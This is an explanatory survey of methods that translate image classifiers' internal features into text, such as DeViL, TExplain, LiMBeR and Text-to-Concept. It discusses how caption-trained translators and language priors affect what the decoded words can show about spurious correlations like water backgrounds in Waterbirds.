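# Decoding the features of image models into text to study what the models have learned

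## What it means to turn an image model's features into words

Methods that decode image features into text belong to interpretability research, the part of machine learning that studies what trained networks compute. An image model, such as a program that names the bird in a photograph, turns each picture into a long list of unlabelled numbers and works from that list. A decoding method translates the numbers into ordinary words, such as "a duck swimming in a lake", so that a person can read some of what the model has extracted. Researchers use this text to find out what a model has learned, and especially whether it has learned the wrong thing, such as recognising ducks by the water around them.

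### From pixels to a class

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In the usual format, each pixel of a colour picture has three values from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A 384-by-384-pixel photograph of a duck on a lake is therefore a list of 442,368 numbers, and no single number represents "duck" or "water".

An image classifier's encoder is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights (adjustable numbers set by training) and passes the result on. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given picture is the feature vector at that layer. Later layers tend to hold more specific information. *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. For one photograph, the text decoded from an earlier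 layer mentioned "a plate of food", and the text from the last convolutional layer mentioned "pizza on a wooden table". Most decoding methods start with the feature vector from the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier's final step.

That final step is the linear classification layer. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models*, write it in one line:

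o = softmax(f · W)

Here f is the feature vector and W is a table of weights with one column per class. To get the score for "waterbird", the layer multiplies each feature by the matching weight in the waterbird column and adds the products. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that sum to 1. If the duck scores 2.0 for "waterbird" and 0.5 for "landbird", the probabilities are about 82% and 18%. Classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, do the same with 1,000 classes.

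Training sets all these weights by running labelled pictures through the network and adjusting the weights in small steps, so that the right label becomes more probable. A researcher can then freeze the network, which means leaving its weights unchanged while training some other part. Decoding methods usually freeze the classifier because, as Sammani and colleagues point out, retraining it would change how it gets from features to classes, and the text would then describe a different model from the one under study.

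### From features to a sentence

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model computes a single vector from the text so far, then multiplies it with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary to give that token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each step is therefore a classification, with tokens as the classes instead of bird types.

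The features of the duck picture cannot go directly into a language model, because the image model and the language model were built separately and their numbers don't correspond. The features first have to pass through a translator. In DeViL, the method of Dani and colleagues, the translator is a small trained network that turns image features into a short series of prefix vectors, which go where the vectors for a text's opening words normally would. The frozen language model, here called the language decoder, then computes the probability of each next token given the prefix and the tokens already written. *TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar arrangement on the penultimate layer and decodes many sentences for each picture.

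Suppose the decoder has written "a duck swimming in the". The next word will probably be "water", for two possible reasons. The features may carry information about water, which the translator has passed on. But a language model trained on English sentences will also tend to write "water" without any information from the picture, because sentences about swimming ducks often continue that way. This tendency is called the language prior. The finished sentence doesn't show whether "water" came from the features or from the language prior.

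Some image models need no separate translator to turn their features into words, because they learned from pictures and text together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known of these, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N matching pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step compared over a billion combinations.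 This training produces a shared space where a picture of a duck on a lake is close to the sentence "a duck on a lake". To classify a picture, a user writes the class names as sentences and picks the one closest to the picture, so the list of classes can change without retraining.

An ordinary classifier has no feature space shared with text, and its features may differ in length from a text encoder's vectors. Replacing it with CLIP would not help someone understand that particular classifier, and Sammani and colleagues note that specialised models often outperform CLIP-like ones at their own task. Instead, a translator has to map the classifier's features either into a language decoder or into a text encoder's space, where they can be compared with sentences.

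### Training pictures and new pictures

A model's training set is the pictures used to set its weights, and a held-out set is pictures not used in training. A held-out set from the same source as the training set tests whether the model has done more than memorise. A systematic difference between the two sets is called a distribution shift. Lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh give a geographic example, in which classifiers trained on pictures from one part of the world misclassify mailboxes and running tracks from another because the objects and their surroundings look different there.

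Distribution shift harms a model most when the model has learned a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects several examples from earlier work. Most ImageNet pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, also show the fisherman holding it. Networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital.

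The standard laboratory case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They combined photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, mostly matched to the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network they trained in the ordinary way got 97.3% of test pictures right on average, which hid an accuracy of 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

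### What a heat map leaves out

Before turning to text, researchers mostly inspected image classifiers with heat maps, which colour the pixels of a picture by how much they mattered to the prediction. The simplest kind, a saliency map, shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score. Researchers make other kinds by covering parts of the picture and measuring how far the score falls.

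A heat map of the duck picture might be brightest along the waterline, but it can't show whether that is because of the water, the duck's reflection, or the shape of its belly. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found the same problem with a picture of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heat map highlighted the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe, but didn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered. Their heat maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the bird. They also show three faces that a network had sorted by age, with the eye region highlighted in all three. Their closer analysis traced the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest mainly to wrinkles.

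Achtibat and colleagues fill this gap with example pictures that show what a given part of the network responds to. Words can also fill it, with the advantage that a computer can count them over thousands of pictures.

A heat map is tied to a particular prediction, but a sentence decoded from the whole feature vector describes whatever is prominent in that vector, whether or not it is relevant to the prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, show a picture that a classifier labelled as a cat and for which an earlier text method returned "cushions". The example shows that a word can be true of the picture without explaining why the model answered "cat". They chose it to motivate their own method, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

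### Four claims about water

Suppose that the duck on the lake has gone through the classifier and the translator, and the decoded text contains the word "water". A reader might take this as evidence for any of the following:

- The picture contains water.
- The features encode water.
- The classifier uses water to decide on the class.
- Using water explains the classifier's errors on new pictures.

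Each claim needs different evidence, and none of them guarantees the next.

A person or a captioning model can tell whether a picture contains water without access to the classifier's features. The features encode water if someone can recover from them whether water was there. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict "water" or "no water" from the frozen features. After training, a network's features can omit things that are plainly in the picture. Kirichenko and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of cars or trucks and trained networks to tell cars from trucks. When the digit agreed with the right answer in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, they could still recover the vehicle from the features with high accuracy. When the digit agreed every time, this combination of images was the exception to their finding that networks also learn the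 harder feature, in this case the vehicle.

Recovering a property from features also doesn't guarantee that the features encode it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a probe for grammatical category may rely on the identity of the words and get the category as a by-product. Similarly, features that encoded the duck but not its surroundings might still lead a translator to produce "water", because captions so often mention ducks and water together. Decoded text therefore needs some checking before it supports even the claim that the features encode a property.

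The classifier uses water if its output would change when the information about water in its features changed. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can show that features correlate with a property without showing that the model uses the property in its predictions. For example, suppose the last layer of an image classifier takes a weighted sum of two features, bird shape (+1 for a duck, −1 for a sparrow) and background (+1 for a lake, −1 for a forest). A positive total means "waterbird" and a negative total means "landbird". With a weight of 1 on shape and 2 on background, a duck on a lake scores 3, but a duck in a forest scores −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. With weights of 2 and 0, the duck in the forest scores 2 and is classified correctly. The features are the same in both cases and encode the background equally well, but only the first classifier uses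 it.

Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same thing in real networks, although real features spread a concept over many numbers. Classifiers trained on Waterbirds encoded both the bird and the background. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of pictures where the background did not go with the label, greatly improved accuracy on the hard combinations. A translator like TExplain's reads the penultimate features, which this retraining leaves unchanged, so it would produce the same sentences, with "water" just as frequent, for a classifier that relies on the background and for one that has largely stopped doing so. Ordinary training may not make the word less frequent either. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks keep spurious features in their representations even after they have learned the right ones well.

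A model can also use information that probes barely detect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count simple shapes, then copied internal values from its processing of one picture into that of another. In the middle layers, copying the values at an object's position could change the network's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those values. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the values had no effect. The experiment used a single small network and artificial pictures, but it shows that a concept's absence from the decoded text is weak evidence that the model does not use it.

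Explaining errors on new pictures is harder still, because one has to rule out other causes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures whose backgrounds matched the bird 95% of the time, and it got 73.8% right in its worst group. The same kind of network got 91.9% when trained with no link between bird and background, which is good evidence that the link caused many of the first network's errors. But a network they trained on birds against plain grey got only 75.2% in its worst group on ordinary pictures, presumably because backgrounds of any kind threw it off. It failed almost as often as the first network, even though its training pictures had no spurious correlation between bird and background.

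We then need to ask which of these four claims decoded text can support, and what further evidence the rest need. Decoding more pictures and counting the words reduces the noise in the text, but even a thousand occurrences of "water" may show only that the pictures contained water.

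## Translators trained on captioned images

The first methods for decoding a classifier's features into sentences trained their translators on captioned images. The translator sits between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, and training changes only the translator's weights. The design comes from image captioning, where ClipCap (2021) trained a small network to connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Over the next two years, several groups used much the same design to study the encoder rather than to caption images.

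### The caption loss

Each training example is a picture with a caption. The encoder computes the picture's features, the translator turns them into a series of vectors z, and the language decoder treats z as the opening of a text. The training program then looks up the probability that the decoder gives to each token of the real caption. In simplified notation, the loss that Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, minimise for current models of this kind is

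L = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | z, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here tₖ is the k-th token of the caption, and p is its probability given the translated features and the caption's earlier tokens. The loss is zero if every token gets a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall. The DeViL paper omits the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising the sum without it would make the captions less probable.

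Suppose the caption is "a duck swimming in the water". Without information from the picture, the language decoder might give "duck" a probability of 0.001 after "a", and "water" a probability of 0.6 after "a duck swimming in the". If the translated features raise these to 0.5 and 0.9, the loss falls by about 6.2 for "duck" and 0.4 for "water". Training therefore pushes the translator much harder to convey information about the duck than about the water, because the decoder can mostly predict "water" from the preceding words.

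The loss also explains how the decoded text can mention water even when the encoder registers ducks but discards their surroundings. Suppose that 70% of captions for duck pictures mention water. The loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the best possible translator makes the decoder mention water in about 70% of its sentences for duck pictures. Better training would not prevent this, because it happens even with a perfectly trained translator.

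### Sampling a thousand sentences

Taghanaki and colleagues built TExplain to interpret classifiers trained without text. Their classifier is a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. An image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 576 patches, and the network adds one token that belongs to no patch. Just before the classification layer, each of these 577 tokens has a vector of 768 numbers.

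TExplain joins all the vectors into a list of 443,136 numbers, slightly more than the 442,368 in the picture. These features therefore have room for many details that don't affect the classification. In the original ViT design, the classification layer's only input is the extra token's vector. If TExplain's classifier follows that design, the translator receives 576 vectors that the classification layer does not.

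The translator has three layers and feeds its output into the text decoder of a frozen BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. It was trained on about 14 million image-caption pairs from five collections. People wrote the captions in two of them, COCO and Visual Genome, to describe the pictures, while the captions in the other three came from the web. The translator made 20 passes over the four collections other than COCO, then five over COCO. Because COCO came last, its style of description probably had extra influence on the translator's text.

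To interpret an image, TExplain samples 1,000 sentences from the image's features by nucleus sampling. At each step, this method keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a chosen total probability (0.95 in TExplain), then draws one at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the decoder gives "water" 0.60, "lake" 0.20, "pond" 0.10 and "river" 0.06, the method keeps these four, which total 0.96, and discards the rest. It then draws "water" with a probability of 0.60/0.96, or 62.5%.

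Each sentence has 20 to 30 words, so each picture yields 20,000 to 30,000 words. TExplain drops the rare words and draws the rest as a word cloud, sized by frequency. For a whole class, it pools the sentences from all the pictures. Taghanaki and colleagues made these clouds for Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, ran three tests of whether the words reflected the features, and used the words to decide what to mask in training pictures.

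Taghanaki and colleagues argue that keeping only frequent words reduces hallucination, meaning words that the language model produces without support from the features. This should remove random errors, which differ from one sentence to the next, but the language prior biases all 1,000 sentences the same way. In the duck example, "water" would easily pass the filter with its 700 mentions. The minimum length may make this worse. COCO captions are usually about ten words long, so the decoder has to continue well past a caption's normal length, and the later words may depend more on the language prior than on the picture. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend more checks that the language model's biases do not end up in the explanation.

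### Decoding a single layer or location

TExplain describes a whole picture from one layer's features. DeViL, which Dani and colleagues published in the same year, can describe features from any of several layers, or from a single location in the picture. Its translator is a 12-layer transformer that takes the image features and ten learned prefix vectors as input, and passes only the ten transformed prefix vectors to the language decoder. DeViL generates one sentence, compared with TExplain's thousand, by choosing the most probable token at each step.

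Captions describe whole pictures, which makes it hard to use them to train a translator to describe single locations. Each layer of an image network has a grid of locations, with one feature vector per location. During training, DeViL averages each layer's vectors into one pooled vector and gives the translator the pooled vectors of several layers at once. It randomly removes some locations before averaging, and also whole layers, both with a probability of 0.5, so the translator sometimes receives just one layer, averaged over only part of the picture. To describe a single location later, DeViL gives the translator that location's vector alone, without averaging. The random removals make the training inputs more similar to this vector.

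Dani and colleagues tested these removals, a form of dropout, by comparing the decoded text with human captions. Their main measure was CIDEr, which counts the words and short phrases that the two share and gives more weight to rarer ones. They used a CLIP ViT encoder. When the translator received only the last layer, training without dropout gave a CIDEr score of 4.7. Dropping layers raised the score to 73.7, and dropping locations as well raised it to 75.9. With features from all layers, the scores for the same three training methods were 82.6, 83.3 and 86.3.

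The encoder was the same every time, so the score of 4.7 can't mean that its last layer held no information about the pictures. The translator had never received one layer by itself. Irrelevant text can therefore come from an unfamiliar kind of input, so it is not good evidence that the encoder failed to learn something.

The training captions came from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a collection of three million pictures from the web. On its validation pictures, DeViL scored as follows with features from all the chosen layers:

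| Encoder | Language decoder | Trained parameters | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | OPT-125M | 88 million | 65.7 |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP | OPT-125M | 88 million | 78.4 |
| ViT from CLIP | OPT-125M | 88 million | 86.3 |
| ViT from CLIP | GPT-2 | 40 million | 76.6 |

ClipCap scored 71.8 with the same type of encoder and GPT-2, and LEMON, a much larger captioning system, scored 104.4. These scores measure how closely the text matches people's descriptions of the pictures. If a classifier used only a small part of the picture, a perfectly faithful decoding of its features could score low.

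The text also changes with the layer. For a photograph of a school bus, DeViL decoded "bus" from the last layer of CLIP's ViT, "yellow" from a middle layer and "square" from an early one. Over many pictures, the text from layer 49 of CLIP's ResNet-50 contained 5,228 different words and had a CIDEr score of 71.2, compared with 3,374 words and 34.6 for layer 21. Dani and colleagues interpret this as the familiar progression from simple patterns to objects. Some of the difference may instead come from the loss, because common, vague words are the safest output when the features contain little information about the object.

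Vagueness is less able to explain the results of another of their tests. They cut squares of different sizes from the middle of each picture and used CLIP to compare them with the text decoded from the central location. Text from layer 21 most often matched a square 64 pixels wide, and text from layer 49 most often matched the full picture, which is 224 pixels wide. This pattern would be expected if the text depended on the features, since later layers combine information from larger areas.

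DeViL was also trained on over 50,000 descriptions that people had written of the image regions that most activated individual neurons. Its descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the human ones than those of MILAN, the method published with this dataset, with a BERTScore of 0.382 against 0.362. ClipCap scored 0.381.

DeViL can make a heat map of an image for any word, even one that isn't among the classifier's classes. Its creators call this open-vocabulary saliency. For each location, DeViL gives the features to the language decoder and records the probability of the chosen word. The map for "animal" highlighted both a cat and a dog. In a picture that contained the written word "pizza", the map for "pizza" highlighted the writing when DeViL used CLIP's encoders, but not when it used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP is known to respond to writing in pictures, so the difference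 probably comes from the encoders, although Dani and colleagues show only a few selected cases.

These maps reflect the classifier's decisions less closely than those of Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that uses the gradient of the class score, or how the score responds to small changes in the features. Dani and colleagues removed pixels in each map's order of importance and tracked the probability of the class, which should fall fast if the map ranks the important pixels first. For the last layer of ResNet-50, DeViL scored 0.466 and Grad-CAM 0.342, where lower is better. When they added pixels in that order instead, DeViL scored 0.697 and Grad-CAM 0.763, where higher is better. DeViL did better in only one of the six comparisons, adding pixels for layer 21. Grad-CAM had an advantage because it uses the classifier's output and DeViL doesn't. DeViL's sentences are also generated without using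 the class the model chose.

### Encoders trained with and without language

A powerful translator could do much of the interpretation itself. To limit this, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2023), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used a method called LiMBeR, in which the translator is a single linear map and each output number is a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers. If such a simple map is enough for a language model to describe the picture, the encoder's features must already have a structure similar to the language model's own.

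They trained such maps on CC3M for several frozen encoders, each paired with GPT-J, a frozen language model with 6 billion parameters. Three of the encoders differed in how much language their training involved. CLIP learned from full captions. NFRN50, a type of ResNet, learned from class labels, which carry some language because they sort pictures by the words people use for them. BEIT learned only to fill in hidden parts of pictures. As controls, they added untrained versions of NFRN50 and BEIT with random weights.

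One test scored the text against human captions from COCO, using a variant of CIDEr. Another used 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and checked whether the text named the right kind.

| Encoder | Training | Caption score on COCO | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NFRN50 | Pictures with class labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | Pictures only | 22.3 | 13% |
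| BEIT, fine-tuned | Pictures, then class labels | 51.0 | not reported |
| NFRN50, random weights | None | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT, random weights | None | 5.2 | not reported |

The results with random encoders show that a translator and a language model can't produce relevant text by themselves, though the text was still fluent. For a picture of a giraffe, the text from the random NFRN50 was "a man and a woman in a field of flowers". Sentences like this come from the captions and the language prior, but a reader can't tell that from the wording.

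The scores rise with the amount of language in the encoder's training, but the encoders also differed in how many input vectors they gave the language model. CLIP's features became 144 vectors, BEIT's 196 and NFRN50's two, and Merullo and colleagues did not control for this. The fine-tuned BEIT is better evidence because it differs from the original only in its further training on class labels, which more than doubled its caption score.

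The animal test probably understates how often the text was right, because the program checked the text one word at a time and some animals have two-word names. In the appendix where Merullo and colleagues list results for each animal, every encoder scored zero on Siamese cats, Persian cats, German shepherds, polar bears, spider monkeys and blue whales.

Merullo and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers and found that the animals named in BEIT's text were usually similar to the right ones. On a similarity scale based on a taxonomy of words, these mistakes averaged 0.80, only slightly above the 0.76 for animals picked at random. Their comparison of the animals' properties, such as stripes or flippers, is more convincing. BEIT scored 0.89, against 0.74 for a random encoder and 0.71 for random picks. Even when the text names the wrong animal, it seems to contain coarse information about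 the right one from BEIT's features.

This matters when comparing two image models by their decoded text. A model trained on class labels tends to give more specific words than one trained on pictures alone, partly because its features are easier to translate, and perhaps also because it has learned more about those categories. Merullo and colleagues trained probes on the features and found that BEIT's contained less information about object categories than the other two encoders', though far more than random features. Krojer and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. On a scale from 1 to 10, captions made from the features of CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from text, averaged 6.8, while those from DINOv2, which learned only from pictures, averaged 4.4.

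### What the language decoder contributes

The language decoder computes the probability in the caption loss, so the decoded text depends on the choice of decoder, even if the encoder stays the same. With the same CLIP encoder, DeViL scored 86.3 with OPT and 76.6 with GPT-2. However, Dani and colleagues also used a smaller translator with GPT-2, to match ClipCap, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the language model.

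In a more controlled comparison, Krojer and colleagues combined three encoders with three frozen language models, using the same translator design, pictures and captions. They compared each translated vector with the language model's own word vectors, and had GPT-5 judge whether the nearest words fitted that part of the picture. The share of vectors with a fitting word varied widely with the language model. It was 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3, and less than 20% with Qwen2.

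A language model can also answer many questions about a picture without seeing it. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-J four worked examples followed by a question about a picture, and it got 37.0% right without the picture. It got 37.4% with features from a random encoder, 39.2% with NFRN50's and 40.3% with CLIP's. The results varied widely by kind of question. Accuracy rose from 10.2% without a picture to 63.6% with CLIP's features on questions beginning "what animal is", but fell slightly, from 64.1% to 61.1%, on those beginning "is the". Decoded words are more informative when the language model was unlikely to have guessed them.

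Merullo and colleagues call one effect of the language prior "LM runoff". After correctly writing "the beach", a language model may go on to "building a sandcastle", whether or not the features contain a sandcastle. They think the problem is limited, since their results show that at least some information about the picture gets through, but that its precise extent is impossible to know. A plausible guess may do little harm in a caption, but it does a lot in a study of spurious correlations, because the words being studied, such as "water" for a duck, are the ones that a language model would guess.

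The decoder sometimes does more than guess from text alone. *LiMBeR* used the simplest possible translator, but the language model's own layers continue to process the translated features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) examines how far this processing makes up for weak features. If it does, clear text may make the encoder seem better than it is.

### What captions leave out

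The caption loss doesn't include the classifier's prediction. It trains the translator to pass on whatever helps predict what people write about pictures, and people don't write captions to explain classifiers. Training therefore doesn't teach the translator to mention a feature that matters to the classifier but that people leave out of captions. For instance, a translator whose training captions never mentioned the metal tokens in chest X-rays would not mention them either.

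DeViL gives an example of such a loss. When CLIP's ResNet-50 classified a picture of a dog among the ImageNet classes, it gave "American Staffordshire Terrier" a probability of 44%. DeViL, using the same encoder's features, recognised a dog but failed to name the breed. Dani and colleagues conclude that their translator was at fault, and suspect the vocabulary of CC3M, where breeds are rare. Other sentences from DeViL also reflect that dataset. CC3M's creators replaced many specific names with general terms, which probably explains why DeViL described birds in a garden as "biological species" and a skier as "person".

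*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of what captions omit. People leave out what seems obvious or beside the point, so they write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left. Kamath and colleagues searched several datasets for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to estimate how often the words actually described the picture. In COCO, 3.7% of captions described positions, 10.4% gave counts, and about 0.1% each used negation or referred to time. In LAION, a collection of two billion pictures with text from the web, only 0.1% described positions, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

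Changing the instructions for collecting captions helps with this problem, but collecting more captions of the same kind would not. For the same COCO pictures, the instructions used for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many counts and descriptions of position as COCO's own. A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on, say, an object's position could therefore collect training captions that mention it. But the researcher would need to know in advance what to look for, which takes away part of the appeal of open-ended text.

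Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and most have the same three-part design. Studies of them confirm that information can be present in the features but missing from the text. *Sophon* (2026) tested whether such models could tell directions in space. Linear probes recovered the direction from every encoder with 83–85% accuracy, but the models' answers were no better than chance. The information survived inside the language model and was lost only when it produced an answer. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar loss for the slant of textured surfaces and also attributes it to the language side rather than the encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) had already compared such models' answers with probes trained on the features at the encoder, after the translator and at the language model's output. For a translator trained on captioned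 images, the same three probes would show the stage at which a missing concept was lost.

### Developments since 2025

The architecture is still widely used. Krojer and colleagues built nine of their models as TExplain does, by training a three-layer translator between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, but they used modern components and captions that average 167 words. Longer captions leave out less, but people still decide what goes into them.

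The main contribution of LatentLens is a way to read the translated features without having the language model write a sentence. It first runs about three million short picture descriptions through the language model and stores the vector for each word in its context, at several layers. It then finds the stored vectors closest to a translated image vector. For a patch showing part of a tower, the closest might be "clocks" in the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks". The method chooses words by how close their vectors are to the image vector, rather than by how often they follow other words in text. This removes the most direct way for the language prior to influence the result, although the stored vectors still come from the language model.

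On average across 15 models, GPT-5 judged that LatentLens gave fitting descriptions for 68% of the image vectors, compared with 32% when Krojer and colleagues used the language model's input word vectors and 24% when they used its output vectors. LatentLens found fitting words for most vectors in every model, which suggests that the large gaps between language models seen with the input word vectors were partly an effect of the measurement. GPT-5 judged only whether the words fitted the picture, so these scores don't show whether the encoder used that information.

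Research on explaining classifiers has moved away from translators trained on captions. To avoid answers like "cushions" for a cat, Yamauchi and colleagues translate only the features that contributed most to the predicted class. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) likewise selects text by its influence on the prediction, without using annotated explanations or retraining the classifier.

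Many of these newer methods compare features with sentences in CLIP's shared space, so they don't need their own captioned training set. But CLIP learned that space from pictures and text on the web, and Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP-type models do poorly at the kinds of description that web captions leave out. Working without a captioned training set is therefore more likely to remove the language decoder's guesses than the bias of the captions.

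## Methods that reach text without training on captions

Captions pair features with words, so a method that doesn't train on them needs another way to connect the two. Text-to-Concept uses CLIP, whose image and text encoders already share a space. TextUnlock uses the names of the classifier's own classes. MILAN, which describes single neurons rather than whole images, uses people's descriptions of the image regions that activate a neuron.

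### A linear map into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connected image models to CLIP with a single linear layer. They ran ImageNet's training pictures through both a model's encoder and CLIP's image encoder, which gave two vectors for each picture. They then chose the weights W and offsets b that minimise

(1/N) Σₓ ‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

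Here f(x) is the model's feature vector for picture x, g(x) is CLIP's image vector for the same picture, and N is the number of pictures. The formula gives the average squared distance between the mapped features and CLIP's vectors, and it uses no captions or class labels. Moayeri and colleagues kept the map linear because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features.

To score a picture for a concept such as "red food", the method puts the phrase into templates like "a photo of red food", runs these through CLIP's text encoder and averages the results. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the picture's features after they are mapped into CLIP's space. Once the map exists, a new phrase needs no further training.

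They tested the scores by assigning each picture the closest class name, as CLIP does. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy at sorting pictures into 17 broad categories. On RIVAL10, a dataset with labels for 28 attributes, the scores from a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.8, meaning that a picture with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time.

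Most of the models beat CLIP at naming colours, but they did only slightly better than chance at naming digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models never learned what distinguishes digits, since this would be of little use on ImageNet. Another possible explanation is that the map discards information about digits that the features do contain, because its weights minimise the error on ImageNet pictures, where digits are rare.

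The same scores can compare two sets of pictures. ImageNet classifiers do poorly on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes. With the mapped features of a ResNet-50, ObjectNet's pictures scored significantly higher for "indoors" than ImageNet's. This difference is real, but anyone looking at the pictures could have found it, and it doesn't show that the indoor settings caused the classifier's errors.

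A researcher still has to think of "indoors" before scoring it. To get words without choosing them in advance, Moayeri and colleagues passed mapped vectors to ZeroCap, an existing method that guides the language model GPT-2 towards text that fits a CLIP vector. For each class's column of weights in the classification layer, GPT-2 completed the phrase "Image of a" with one word. People judged the word relevant to a collage of pictures from the class for 92–95% of the classes, depending on the model.

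This test puts no picture through the network, so the words can't simply describe a picture's contents. But the test is lenient, because "dog" would be relevant to all of ImageNet's many dog breeds. The result therefore doesn't show that the words distinguish one breed from another.

### What the map takes from CLIP

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a later version of *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis object to using CLIP to explain classifiers. The explanation then depends on which things CLIP represents as similar, and they think this differs little from replacing the classifier with a CLIP-based model. They add that CLIP's biases, such as its sensitivity to text in images, may carry over.

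This objection is too strong if it means that the text describes only CLIP. CLIP's image encoder doesn't process the new picture, so any information specific to that picture has to come through the classifier's features. If the text described only CLIP, it would also be hard to explain why most of the mapped models beat CLIP at colours.

The map does absorb associations from its training pictures, however. Suppose that one number in CLIP's vector is 1 for pictures with water and 0 for the rest, and that a classifier's features encode ducks but not their surroundings. If 70% of the duck pictures show water and the map predicts p for every duck, its average squared error on ducks is

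0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

This is lowest at p = 0.7. The best map therefore gives every duck a high score for water, even a duck on grass. The caption loss had the same problem. Replacing captions with CLIP's vectors removes the language prior from this step, but the translator can still infer water from ducks.

Another weakness is that the map is fitted to CLIP's image vectors, while the concepts are text vectors. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses such maps as a "semantic lens" on image models, but points out that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. A similarity of 0.25 with "water", for example, therefore means little by itself. Similarities are more useful for ranking pictures or phrases.

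Yamauchi and colleagues kept the linear map but changed its input. They designed their method, TEXTER, to avoid answers like "cushions" for a cat. It finds the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class and generates a synthetic picture that activates them strongly. It then runs this picture through the classifier, maps the resulting features into CLIP's space and picks the closest descriptions from a list. For the cat, it picked "whisker spots".

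Synthetic pictures don't always preserve what drove the prediction. The classifier gave them the original class 92% of the time for a ResNet-50, but only 11% of the time for a vision transformer. The transformer's figure rose to 99% when Yamauchi and colleagues replaced its neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (described below).

TEXTER's descriptions all come from a list of 130 candidates. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the picture and the class. Most of the candidates are therefore things people would expect of the class. If the classifier relied on something unexpected, TEXTER could name it only if one of the two models had happened to include it.

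### Matching the classifier's own output

Sammani and colleagues avoid CLIP by using the class names that every classifier already has. Their method, TextUnlock, works with an ordinary text encoder, which turns sentences into vectors but has never been trained with pictures. They used MiniLM, whose vectors have 384 numbers.

The text encoder turns each class name into a vector uᵢ, using the prompt "an image of a {class}". A small three-layer network maps the classifier's feature vector f to a vector f̃ of the same length as uᵢ. The similarity sᵢ between f̃ and uᵢ then serves as the score for class i, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the small network, to minimise

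L = −Σᵢ oᵢ log(e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ)

Here oᵢ is the probability that the original classifier assigns to class i. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so the network learns to reproduce the classifier's errors as well as its correct predictions.

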